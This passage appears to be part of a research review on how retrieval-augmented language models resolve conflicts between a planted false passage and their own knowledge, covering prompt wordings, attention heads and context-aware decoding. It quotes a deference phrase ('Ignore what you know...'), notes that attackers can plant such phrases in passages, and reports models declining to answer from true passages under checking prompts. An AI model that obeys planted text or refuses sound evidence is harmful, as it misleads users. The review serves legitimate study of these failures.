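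A model is more likely to keep its own answer when a passage supports it. Xie and colleagues measured this with the memorization ratio, which is the share of answers that match the model's memory, leaving out answers that match neither the memory nor the contradicting passages. ChatGPT's ratio was 3.7% with two contradicting passages, 30.0% with one supporting and two contradicting, 43.0% with one of each, and 86.2% with two supporting and one contradicting. Xie and colleagues describe the models' preference for supporting passages as confirmation bias. That description fits GPT-4, which kept its memory answer half the time even with one supporting passage and two contradicting ones. It fits ChatGPT less well, because a model with no preference would score 50% with one passage of each kind, and ChatGPT scored 43.0%.

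The order of the passages also mattered. With one passage on each side, the ratio for Llama 2 7B was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second, so the model usually followed the second passage. ChatGPT slightly favored the first passage, and order had little effect on GPT-4. A retriever that lists its best match first could therefore help one model and hurt another.

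Adding more documents can also make a model less likely to adopt a false answer from one of them. When Wu and colleagues added four documents on similar subjects to the altered one, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. Some of the added documents may have supported the true answer. With the added documents, GPT-4o also used the original document less often when it was correct (86.8% of the time instead of 90.3%).

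### How well known the fact is

Researchers often measure how well known a fact is with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. Mallen and colleagues published it in 2022. They generated the questions from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and gave each a popularity score based on the monthly Wikipedia views of its subject. A subject whose page gets more views has probably also appeared more often in the text that models learn from.

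Jeripity Venkata took the 450 questions from PopQA. As the table shows, four of the five models adopted the false answer much less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones when their own answer was already in the conversation. When the models saw only the false sentence, popularity made little difference except for Llama 4 Maverick, which adopted the false answer for 94.7% of obscure facts and 72.0% of well-known ones.

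However, these results don't separate the effect of a film's obscurity from the effect of the model not knowing the answer. The test kept questions that the models couldn't answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 52.0% of the test's questions correctly closed-book. For an obscure film, the "memory answer" was therefore often a wrong guess, and a model may give up guesses more easily than things it knows. When the prompt only reported Llama 4 Maverick's earlier answer, the model adopted the false sentence 83.0% of the time when that answer had been wrong and 56.6% of the time when it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

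Xie and colleagues removed questions on which a model's memory was unstable and still found an effect of popularity. When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its own answer and one contradicting it, its memorization ratio was about 80% for the most popular questions, compared with 65% overall.

*Memory vs. Context?* used how often a country's name appears in ordinary text as a stand-in for how often it appears in training data. In 17 of the 31 models, memory answers were clearly more common for frequently mentioned countries. Pythia-12B gave the true capital for 10.9% of the prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and for 74.5% of those about the most-mentioned tenth. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, showed no such trend, with 11.4% for the least-mentioned tenth and 9.3% for the most-mentioned. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, so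 even the rarest countries may have appeared often enough in Qwen3's training data for it to store their capitals firmly. Alternatively, the frequency measure may be a poor match for Qwen3's training data.

A model can also be more likely to take a passage's false answer when that answer is well known. Longpre and colleagues replaced people's names in passages with those of more or less famous people. On questions like those it had trained on, their model answered with the famous names more often than the obscure ones.

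### The model's confidence

Popularity is an indirect measure of a model's confidence in its answer. Wu and colleagues used a more direct one, the average probability that a model gave to the words of its closed-book answer, for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which make these probabilities available. In all six subject areas, the models adopted the document's value less often when their own answer had been more probable. Each 10-point rise in the probability lowered the adoption rate by 1 to 4.5 points (slopes of −0.1 to −0.45). Even the steepest slope implies a difference of only 45 points between no confidence and complete confidence, so a confident model may still adopt a false value.

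Wu and colleagues used this relationship to choose between two answers from the model, one given with the document and its own answer, given without it. Keeping the answer with the higher probability raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. But the probabilities of the two kinds of answer were distributed very differently, so they also tried ranking each answer's probability against others of the same kind and keeping the answer with the higher rank. This raised accuracy to 75.4%. With the ranking method, GPT-4o rejected far more false documents than it had originally, but it also wrongly kept its own answer four times as often.

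A false passage can also lower a model's confidence in its answer. Longpre and colleagues found that their model was less confident with the altered passage than with the original for 74% of its training questions and 64% of new questions with unfamiliar answers. An operator could have the system decline to answer when confidence is low, but this would replace some wrong answers with no answer and miss the many cases in which a false passage leaves confidence unchanged or raises it.

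### Size and training

In *Memory vs. Context?*, larger models tended to give more memory answers. The rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memory answers was +0.53 across all 31 models and six kinds of fact, where +1 would mean that the share always rose with size. The correlation was positive for each kind of fact, from +0.43 for official languages to +0.81 for book authors and company founders.

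Part of this correlation arises because larger models can answer more questions correctly from memory. The study included questions that a model couldn't answer without the passage. For example, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no correct answer of their own to give. The correlation was weakest for official languages and national capitals, which all but the smallest models recalled well. This suggests that the pooled correlation overstates the effect of size itself.

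Within a family, a larger model may rely on memory less than a smaller one. On questions about capitals, Qwen3-8B gave the memory answer about 29% of the time and Qwen3-14B about 1%. Xie and colleagues, however, found that larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models kept their memory answers more often than smaller ones when a passage contained a crude word substitution. But when two fluent passages contradicted their memory, the memorization ratios on PopQA were low at both sizes (2.6% and 3.0% for Llama 2).

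After a model has learned from general text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions or reason step by step. This post-training lowered the share of memory answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Mistral's Ministral-3. In the versions of Ministral-3 that reason step by step, it lowered the share by 5.0 points. Some individual changes were much larger. On questions about book authors, Qwen3-8B gave 59.8 points fewer memory answers after post-training, while the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct gave 61.6 points more.

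These figures may not carry over to chatbots. To treat all models alike, the researchers gave them plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat models expect, and cut the output off after ten tokens, so reasoning models had no room to reason.

A model's general ability is also a poor predictor of how well it chooses between sources. GPT-4o led a popular ranking of chatbots in June 2024, but Wu and colleagues found that when only its memory was correct, it adopted the document's false value 60.8% of the time. The 2024 version of Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When only the document was correct, both models used it in about 90% of cases. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling true documents from false ones. If it had simply been more likely to reject documents in general, it would also have rejected more of the true ones.

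### Question wording and instructions

The largest effects in both 2026 studies came from a few words in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* compared five ways of asking for a capital after the same false sentence. Qwen3-14B preferred the memory answer in 0% of cases when the prompt used the standard question, 71.0% when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is" for the model to complete, and 95.0% when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". "Of course" may make a well-known fact the more natural continuation, though the study didn't test why the wording works.

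This 95-point difference is the largest among all 31 models. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, apparently from a separate comparison within the Pythia family, where wording changed the share of passage answers by at least 80 points. The old GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points. Because models differ this much in their sensitivity to wording, rewording the question could completely change a ranking of models by their reliance on memory.

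Jeripity Venkata varied the instruction instead. On 100 of the PopQA questions, all five models gave the false answer practically every time when they were told to use only the document, which consisted of the false sentence. When they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate of false answers fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. The test doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the warning.

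For most of the models, an instruction to ignore the false sentence had a larger effect than any other change in the study. DeepSeek V3 was an exception, because having its own answer in the conversation lowered its rate of false answers by about 43 points, compared with 29 for the instruction. Gemini almost always adopted the false sentence, even after giving its own answer, but it could ignore the sentence when told to. Its high adoption rate was therefore a default and not due to a lack of knowledge.

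When the models were told to use memory, a fact's popularity still affected their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer for 11.8% of the obscure facts and none of the well-known ones, while DeepSeek V3 gave it for 76.5% of the obscure facts and 39.4% of the well-known ones. An instruction to rely on memory can help only if the model remembers the correct answer.

Wu and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in 2024. GPT-4 adopted the document's value less often when told it could use its own judgment than when told to follow the document strictly. Adoption also fell more steeply as the model's confidence in its own answer rose.

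### Reasoning over partly fictional documents

The tests described so far ask for a single fact, but memory can also affect how well a model reasons about a document. *MemoReason* measures this with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and 12 questions about each. Some questions require arithmetic, working with dates or other inferences. Each document also has ten fictional versions with different people, places, dates and numbers. Rules keep each version consistent. For example, the dead and the injured still add up to the stated number of casualties.

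All nine models did worse on the fictional versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, scored 95.7% on the real documents and 92.3% on the fictional ones, so its error rate rose by more than three-quarters.

Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictional documents matched the real fact, so a test that counts only answers recalled from memory would miss nearly all of these errors. Familiar names and numbers evidently make reasoning easier in some way other than letting the model recall the answer, but the study doesn't identify how.

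Documents that mixed real and fictional details were harder still. When researchers tested seven models on documents with only some details replaced, accuracy fell as the replaced share rose toward half, then partly recovered as the documents became fully fictional. A fully fictional document contains little that could conflict with what a model learned in training, but a half-altered one makes false claims about people and places covered in that training. An outdated or partly wrong article about a real company is more like the half-altered documents than the fully fictional ones.

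Longer reasoning did not remove the gap between real and fictional documents. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the gap was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 points at the highest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Why models look stubborn in one study and gullible in another

Longpre and colleagues concluded in 2021 that models rely too much on memory, while Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that models readily accept false passages. Jeripity Venkata summarizes these results as 47% memory answers across seven models and 96% passage answers, and attributes the gap to the coherence of the passages. Both figures misrepresent the original studies. Longpre and colleagues reported up to 20% memory answers for one model and up to 75% for another. The 96% matches only ChatGPT's result on PopQA with two opposing passages. For the other seven models in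 that test, the share of passage answers (leaving out "uncertain") ranged from 84% to 98%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning, the lowest share was 55%.

Coherence explains part of the contrast, as Xie and colleagues showed by comparing word substitutions with newly written passages. But models can accept a false statement without a coherent passage around it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted a single unsupported sentence almost every time. A bare sentence contains no leftover clues to the true answer, unlike a passage where a word substitution has put the Washington Monument in London.

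Training also partly explains which answer a model gives. Longpre and colleagues' model was trained with a single passage per question, which often lacked the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) repeated the substitution test with a model that was trained on many passages at once. That model's memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The ratio rose when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often.

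The same model can therefore accept a false claim or reject a correct one, depending on what the search returns. If the only result is a fluent page with a false claim, most models will probably repeat it. If the search returns a correct new report along with several outdated pages that match what the model learned in training, the model is more likely to give the outdated answer.

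## Instructions that tell the model which source to trust

An operator who cannot retrain the model or control what the search returns can still reword the prompt. Jeripity Venkata's tests showed that an instruction to rely on memory, together with a warning about errors, stops some models from repeating a false sentence. Other studies compared such wordings more closely and found that asking a model to check a passage has a different effect from telling it which source to trust, and that a prompt that does both can make models adopt false claims more often.

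### Wording that makes a model defer to the passage

Ordinary phrases are enough to make a model repeat a false passage. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) compares ten of them, placed between a passage with a planted falsehood and the question. One is "Ignore what you know. The context is the only source of truth." Another asks the model to role-play as an assistant in a world where the passage is accurate. With one of the phrasings, Google's open model Gemma gave the planted answer in 80.6% of free-form replies, and in 99.4% when the prompt also asked for a one-word answer. Without that limit, models often stated the planted fact and then took it back, which the study didn't count as following the passage. A request for brevity can therefore remove a correction that the reader would have seen. (An attacker can also plant such phrases inside a passage, but here the operator writes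 them.)

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, compared two instructions on fifteen systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while the soft one let the model's own knowledge override them. The researchers changed one assertion in each passage so that the passage supported a wrong answer, then counted how often a system gave that answer to questions it had answered correctly without the passages. The rate was higher under the strict instruction in every comparison, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on three sets of questions.

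That is what the strict instruction asks for. The effect of asking a model to check the passage is harder to predict.

### A check that increased false adoption

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested such a check on six models from 2024 and 2025, using 3,629 questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' training data ended. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the training cutoff. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three news-style passages of similar length for each question:

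- A true passage supports the correct answer.
- A false passage supports a planted wrong answer.
- An insufficient passage doesn't contain the answer.

Each model first answered without a passage, which served as the closed-book probe, and then with the passages under different prompts. Gemini gave every response one of four labels: Follow (the planted false answer), Stick (the correct answer), Reject (declining to answer) or Wrong (any other error). The main prompts were these:

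| Prompt | Which source wins a conflict | What the model must do with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| No context | Memory | Nothing, since there is no passage |
| Baseline | Whichever answer the model believes | Use it together with memory |
| Context only | Passage | Ignore all outside knowledge |
| Passage-first | Passage | Prefer it, and use memory only if it lacks the answer |
| Verify | Passage, as the "primary basis" | Check that it is sufficient and trustworthy, and decline if not |
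| Soft | Memory, if the passage seems wrong | Weigh it against memory |
| Adversarial-Aware | Memory | Treat it as possibly misleading on purpose |
| Knowledge-Anchor | Memory | Compare it with an answer already given from memory |

OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered from memory that Joe Biden picked Xavier Becerra in December 2020 to lead the US health department. When given a false passage that named Julian Castro, the model still answered Becerra under Baseline but answered Castro under Verify.

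To measure such changes, Lai and Huang compared the two prompts question by question. The change in false adoption, in percentage points, is

Δ = 100 · (b − c) / N

where b is the number of questions on which the model adopted the false answer under Verify but not under Baseline, c is the number on which the reverse happened, and N is the number of questions with both labels. For o4-mini on the older events, 976 questions moved into false adoption and 6 moved out, so Δ = 100 · (976 − 6) / 1,825, or about 53 points.

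The next table shows false adoption with false passages and accuracy with true passages. For each measure, it lists Baseline first and then Verify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unavailable for the older events.

| Model | Older events: false adoption | Older events: accuracy, true passage | Newer events: false adoption | Newer events: accuracy, true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
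| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% | 94.1% → 94.0% | 86.6% → 82.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% | 93.4% → 89.0% | 82.7% → 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |

On the older events, Verify made all five models worse with both kinds of passage. False adoption rose most on questions a model could answer closed-book. For GPT-5.1, it rose by 37.3 points on those questions and by 13.9 points on the others.

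The check fails because Verify's steps only test whether the passage is relevant, sufficient and consistent, and a fluent false passage can be all three. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found the same weakness in small models that had been told to decline when the evidence was poor. They declined reliably when the evidence was missing, but answered 41.6% of the questions that came with a misleading passage. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted error.

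With true passages, nearly all the correct answers that models lost under Verify became refusals (536 of 550 for GPT-5.1). Sometimes a model refused to answer from the true passage but accepted the false one for the same question. Asked which caucus two members of Congress tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini declined to answer from a passage that correctly named the America First Caucus, but accepted "Freedom First Caucus" from the false passage. Lai and Huang don't explain the refusals. Their automatic check required only that a true passage contain the correct answer, so some passages may have supported it poorly. A model could fill such a gap from memory under Baseline, but was supposed to decline under Verify.

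The results differed for the newer events, where the models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions correctly closed-book and so had few correct answers to lose. False adoption fell in three models, hardly changed in two and rose only in o4-mini. Where it fell, the models mostly declined to answer instead of finding the right answer. Of the 247 questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adopting the false answer, it declined 243 and answered 4 correctly.

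Lai and Huang compared further prompts on the 902 newest questions to separate the effect of the check from that of the rule about which source takes priority. Passage-first, which gives the passage priority without a check, raised false adoption above Baseline in all five models tested, by 1.9 to 15.1 points. Verify's rate was lower than Passage-first's in all five, by 1.8 to 17.5 points. Whether Verify's rate was above or below Baseline's depended on the model. For o4-mini, Passage-first raised the rate by 15.1 points and Verify lowered it by only 1.8 from there, leaving it above Baseline. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 6.0 and 17.5, so Verify's rate was below Baseline's.

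The reduction may come from Verify's instruction to decline when a passage looks unreliable, which Passage-first lacks, rather than from the check itself. With two other checking prompts, which let the model fall back on memory if the passage failed the check, o4-mini adopted the false answer more often (89.5% and 93.0%) than under Baseline (82.3%). The comparison also leaves out the older events, where Verify displaced the most correct answers.

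The Adversarial-Aware prompt undid most of that damage. Of the older questions that each model had answered correctly under Baseline but falsely under Verify, GPT-5.1 returned to the correct answer on 546 of 552 (98.9%), o4-mini on 611 of 707 (86.4%) and DeepSeek-V3 on 141 of 171 (82.5%). Removing Verify would also have restored these answers, since they were all correct under Baseline, so the improvement over Baseline is a better measure of the warning's effect. GPT-5.1's false adoption on all older questions fell from 42.7% to about 22%, and o4-mini's from 33.9% to about 25%. Llama 4 Maverick still adopted the false answer on 47.8% of the questions it could answer closed-book.

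These results come from single passages without a named source, and no person checked the labels. GPT-5.1, used as a second judge, gave the same label as Gemini on 92% of a sample of 200.

### What a conflict costs in different tasks

Even when a prompt clearly names the right source for a task, the other source can interfere. Sun and colleagues measured this with five tasks built from the same facts, mostly posed as multiple-choice questions. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-14B.

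| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer only from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Answer only from memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Combine memory with one passage | 89.9 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| Combine two passages, one of which agrees with memory | 87.9 | 59.1 | 61.0 |

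(The "only from" rows give the percentage of correct answers. The others give F1, a score out of 100 that gives partial credit, for example for naming one of two required answers.)

Conflicting text doesn't lower the model's score when the task is only to copy it, since copying doesn't depend on what is true. Implausible claims do the most harm when the model must answer only from the passage, because it is less likely to use them, while plausible claims do the most harm when it must answer only from memory, because it is more likely to use them. GPT-5.2, a newer and much stronger model, had both problems. Besides its losses on the memory task, it scored about 31 points lower on the passage-only task when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the two agreed.

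The combined tasks require the model to report both views when they conflict. With one plausible contradicting passage, Qwen2.5-14B picked exactly the right pair of answers only 2.1% of the time, so its score of 62.7 came almost entirely from partial credit. A user who asks for both sides of a disagreement may therefore get only one.

Sun and colleagues also added an explanation of why the claim was right to the plausible passage. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 70.2 to 85.5 on the passage-only task but lowered it from 25.7 to 4.1 on the memory-only task. Making documents more persuasive improves a system's performance when it should follow them and worsens it otherwise.

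More forceful instructions did not reliably improve scores. The researchers tried three strengths on two small models, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Mistral-7B's average score rose from 45.7 to 49.5, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8. In both models, conflicts had a similar pattern of effects at every strength. When stronger wording doesn't help, a model may need training or a change in how it generates text.

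### Switching between sources on request

Different users of one system may want different sources to win. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested whether models can switch, using three instructions:

- Context-Exclusive: use any relevant information in the passages, even if it is incorrect, and otherwise say "I don't know".
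- Context-First: use relevant information in the passages in the same way, but answer from memory if there is none.
- Memory-First: answer from memory when certain, and otherwise use the passages.

They combined each instruction with passages that agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or were irrelevant to the question. They scored answers on whether they followed the instruction rather than whether they were true, so repeating a false passage counted as correct under Context-Exclusive and as wrong under Memory-First when the model's memory held the correct answer.

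None of the four models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen2.5, answered more than half the questions correctly in all nine combinations. This standard is strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time in each combination, with independent errors, would meet it on only about 39% of the questions (0.9⁹).

Individual instructions affected the model families differently. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the Context-Exclusive instruction raised the Qwen models' scores with contradicting passages by nearly 20 points compared with the other two instructions. It lowered the Llama models' scores by up to 10.2 points. A prompt tuned on one family could therefore perform worse on the other.

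Restricting a model to its passages could also lower accuracy when the passages were right. When the passages agreed with the model's memory, Context-Exclusive lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by up to 12.1 points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 4.1. The researchers examined 100 of these new errors from each model and found that 84% of Qwen's and 63% of Llama's were "I don't know". FutureBench's Verify prompt led to similar refusals.

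### Stating both answers before deciding

Another approach makes the model write out both answers before it chooses. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, call their version Context-Driven Decomposition. The prompt has five steps:

1. Extract the answer that the passage implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the claims responsible and judge whether they violate established history or science.
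5. Resolve the conflict and give the most reliable answer.

They tested it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 2,250 questions, each asked once with the original passage and once with an altered one. Accuracy with altered passages rose from 63.0% under a standard prompt to 78.1% with the five steps. A plain instruction to prefer well-established facts over a conflicting passage achieved about 70% of that gain, reaching 73.5%. The rest of the gain came mostly from passages with swapped names or logical contradictions. On altered dates and distracting evidence, the five steps did no better than the plain instruction.

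The gain doesn't show that the model went back to answering from memory. Without a passage, it answered only 44.7% of these questions correctly, so many of its correct answers probably drew on evidence that the alterations had left in the passage.

With the original passages, the method lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%, a loss of 17.7 points compared with a gain of 15.1 on altered passages. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of passages were misleading, which would take a very poor search engine. Chen and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, not a defense. They also tried using the five steps only when a separate prompt detected a conflict. This sent 30% of the altered passages through the steps and reached 68.5% accuracy, about one point more than expected from choosing 30% at random.

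It's also unclear whether the written comparison determines the answer. The model states its "own" answer in step 2 with the passage already in view, so the passage may have influenced it. To test the later steps, the researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it would trust the passage completely and that no conflict existed. Gemini's accuracy dropped from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same sentence had little effect on three Claude models, although the five steps had improved their accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points. Their written comparison may therefore have had little influence on the answer. Gemini's drop is also hard to interpret, because the inserted sentence is partly an instruction to trust the passage.

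Lai and Huang's results also give little support to this approach. Their Knowledge-Anchor prompt instructs the model to answer from memory first and keep that answer if the passage disagrees. With this prompt, o4-mini adopted the false answer slightly more often than under Baseline (84.1% vs. 82.3%). They also tested o4-mini on 31 newer questions where Verify had displaced a correct answer, asking it to state what it knew and compare that with the passage before answering. It still gave the false answer to 27 of them.

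### Whether prompts only move errors around

A prompt that made a model reject true passages as often as false ones would only replace one kind of error with another. To check for this, the table compares each prompt's effect on false passages with its effect on true ones.

| Change of prompt | Models and questions | With false passages | With true passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline to Verify | GPT-5.1, older events | False adoption 42.7% → 74.8% | Accuracy 92.3% → 62.5% |
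| Baseline to Adversarial-Aware | GPT-5.1, older events | False adoption 42.7% → about 22% | Accuracy changes by less than 1 point |
| Baseline to Adversarial-Aware | o4-mini, 902 newest questions | False adoption 82.3% → 75.2% | Accuracy falls by 2.5 points |
| Baseline to Knowledge-Anchor | o4-mini, 902 newest questions | False adoption 82.3% → 84.1% | No significant change |
| Strict to soft instruction | Seven commercial models, trivia questions | False adoption 21.9% → 9.8% | Accuracy 90.2% → 90.3% |
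| Standard prompt to five-step comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accuracy 63.0% → 78.1% | Accuracy 84.9% → 67.2% |

The objection holds for the five-step comparison. It doesn't fit Verify, which made both kinds of error more common on the older events. Nor does it fit Adversarial-Aware or the soft instruction that Zhou and colleagues tested, which reduced false adoption at little or no cost. Knowledge-Anchor also favors memory, but it didn't reduce false adoption at all. (Soft gave o4-mini its lowest rate of false adoption on the newest questions, 69.0%, but Lai and Huang didn't test it with true passages.)

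The models probably already knew the answers to many of the trivia questions, which may partly explain their high accuracy with true passages. Prior knowledge can't fully explain the *FutureBench* results, because DeepSeek-V3 answered only 749 of the 1,825 older questions correctly closed-book, but its accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of 77.4% under Adversarial-Aware. It must still have been taking many answers from the passages. Zhou and colleagues tested this directly on a smaller set of 500 questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. When the models had been right closed-book, the strict instruction raised false adoption by 14.0 and 9.7 points. When they had been wrong, it didn't clearly help true passages correct them. The soft instruction therefore didn't measurably reduce these corrections, although a test of this size could miss a small reduction.

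Telling a model to be skeptical doesn't always work. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of questions correctly closed-book but only 42.0% with misleading passages, despite an instruction to put the correct answer first and treat the passage with skepticism.

Instructions to use a passage only if it applies have drawbacks of their own. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models passages that were true but answered a slightly different question, such as one giving California's minimum wage for 2016 when the question asked about 2015. Without special instructions, the models switched from a correct closed-book answer to the passage's answer in 29.3% of cases. An instruction to use only applicable passages, and to decline otherwise, roughly halved these errors, mainly because the models declined far more often. It also lowered accuracy when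 the correct passage was supplied, so the error rate alone would overstate the instruction's benefit.

The tests of prompts that favor memory leave out the important case of a model that is confident in an outdated answer. The models mostly couldn't answer questions about the newest events correctly from memory, and the published accuracy figures don't separate questions where a model had an outdated answer from those where it had none. Adversarial-Aware's wording is risky when the model's answer is outdated, because it describes a passage that contradicts the model's knowledge as probably wrong. It would instruct a model that remembers Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive to reject a correct report that John Ternus has succeeded him.

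## Changing the balance by decoding, steering and training

Besides rewording the prompt, an operator who runs an open model on their own computers can change how software picks each word from the model's output, adjust the numbers inside the network while it runs, or retrain it. Several of these methods build on research into how the network combines its memory with the retrieved passage.

### Where memory and passage meet inside the network

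A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately and can store facts. The model predicts the next word at the last position.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave older open models a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and asked for the capital. They set the output of parts of the network to zero and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward blocks mattered mainly in the early layers, where they add stored information about the words in the prompt. In the middle and late layers, attention heads carried the question to the last position and then fetched an answer. Some heads, called memory heads, fetched the true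 capital, while others, called context heads, copied the false one from the prompt.

The country's name in the false sentence helped the model recall the true capital. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, hiding that name from the last position made the true capital less likely, while hiding the false capital made the true one more likely.

Jin and colleagues then removed the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, this raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% when they favored memory, and the share from the passage from 50.3% to 88.8% when they favored the passage. They chose the heads using questions about capitals, and the effect was often weaker on other subjects. In GPT-2 XL, memory answers rose from 59.2% to 97.9% on capitals but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on a set of questions about countries.

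Copying also seems to depend on whether the model treats the passage as relevant. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied ATLAS, a model built for RAG. They asked it for the capital of Sweden and supplied the sentence "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634." ATLAS answered "Milan" with a probability of 98%, although the sentence doesn't mention a capital. Without the words "in Sweden", it answered "Stockholm". When the sentence called Milan "the capital" but didn't name the country, it again answered "Stockholm", with a probability of 51%. In these examples, naming Sweden mattered more than what the sentence claimed about Milan.

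The division into memory heads and context heads is less stable than it first appeared. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested a small Gemma model with two kinds of false text, a single sentence and a coherent paragraph. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer with the single sentence. With the paragraph, removing two of these heads reduced that probability. Removing one of the two raised the probability by 13 percentage points with the sentence but lowered it by 17 points with the paragraph.

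Removing too many heads at once can also reduce the benefit, even if removing each one alone helps. With the coherent paragraph, the unmodified model gave the memory answer a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 when the researchers switched off the best head and 0.24 with the best three, but was only 0.14 with the best ten. Each head works on the output of earlier layers, so removing an early head can change what a later one does. In a simplified two-layer model, Li and colleagues showed that a head that copied from the prompt could start recalling facts once the head before it was removed, so removing both also removed the memory answer.

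Switching off a single attention head is therefore not a reliable way to make a model favor one source, as *Memory vs. Context?* also notes. If the head was chosen using one-sentence conflicts, switching it off may have the opposite effect on a fluent article, which is closer to what a retriever returns.

Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, selects only the attention heads that help with every kind of conflict tested. It runs the model once to record the output of these heads, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of the recorded output. When given coherent false paragraphs, the Gemma model gave the true answer 73.4% of the time with JuICE, 42.4% with heads removed by Jin and colleagues' method, and 0.2% with no change. When there was no conflict, removing heads lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 61.2%, while accuracy with JuICE was 79.1%.

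### Comparing scores with and without the passage

Context-aware decoding leaves the network alone and changes how software chooses each word. A model gives every candidate word or word piece a score, and higher scores become higher probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without the passage at every step and combine the scores:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with passage − a × score without passage

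The number a sets the strength, and a = 0 is ordinary decoding. For example, a model that finished training before Apple changed its chief executive might give these invented scores:

| Answer | With passage | Without passage | Adjusted, a = 0.5 | Adjusted, a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tim Cook" (memory) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| "John Ternus" (passage) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

For "John Ternus" at a = 0.5, the calculation is 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.5. The passage raised this answer's score by 2.0 and lowered Cook's by 1.0, but Cook still led under ordinary decoding. The method amplifies both changes, so Ternus overtakes Cook once a exceeds about 0.17. A negative a reduces both changes by mixing in the scores from memory, and at a = −1 the passage has no effect. Shi and colleagues used only positive values.

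NQ-Swap is a question set built with Longpre and colleagues' substitutions. With a = 1, LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, gave the passage's answer to 37.7% of the NQ-Swap questions, up from 9.6%. LLaMA-30B's accuracy with the original passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, so it had been underusing true passages too. Only the two FLAN-T5 models, whose earlier training included Natural Questions, did worse with the original passages, by 1.5 and 3.0 points.

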